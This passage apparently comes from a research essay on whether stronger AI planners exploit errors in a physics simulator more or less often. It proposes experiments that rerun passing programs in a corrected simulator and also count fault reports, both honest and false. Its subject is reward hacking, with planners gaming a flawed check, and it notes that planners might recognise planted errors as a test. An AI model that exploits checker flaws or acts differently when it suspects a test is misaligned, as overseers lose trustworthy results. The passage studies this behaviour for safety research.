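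Both views could be right about the same planner. Suppose a weaker planner writes a sound program 10% of the time and one that exploits a simulator error 0.1% of the time, so about 1 in 100 of its passing programs is an exploit. A stronger planner might write sound programs 60% of the time. If it writes exploits 0.3% of the time, it exploits errors three times as often, but only about 1 in 200 of its passing programs is an exploit. If it writes them 3% of the time, about 1 in 21 is. Whether a pass becomes more or less reliable depends on which rate grows by the larger factor, and the answer may differ between easy tasks and tasks with few sound solutions.

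A planner that understands a simulator error may exploit it or report it, depending partly on what training rewards. If training rewards only the simulated score, it reinforces fast turns even in a planner that could have predicted the fall. Also rewarding accurate fault reports would encourage the planner to report the error rather than exploit it.

The existing studies don't settle this. Tian and colleagues gave the same planner more rounds, which increases its attempts but not its understanding. Ni and colleagues varied the size of the simulator, not the planner. They found that larger language models were barely better simulators when they lacked the other players' orders. A model with 8 billion parameters got 20.8% of boards correct, compared with 20.1% for one with 1.7 billion.

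A direct test would give planners of different strength the same faulty simulator, the same tasks and the same number of attempts, then run every passing program in a corrected version. The faults should range from common to rare, and some tasks should have very few sound solutions. The share of passing programs that fail in the corrected version should rise with capability if stronger planners mainly find rarer errors, and fall if they mainly need fewer exploits. In the second case, accurate fault reports should also become more common.

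The researchers would have to repeat the test with planners trained on the simulated score, since a planner that reports faults when asked may stop doing so after that training. They would also need to count false reports, because a planner that calls every simulator faulty would otherwise appear to do well. Some of the faults should be real, because a planner might recognise planted errors as a test. One example is the false contacts in the older version of PhysX, which researchers can compare with the fixed version.
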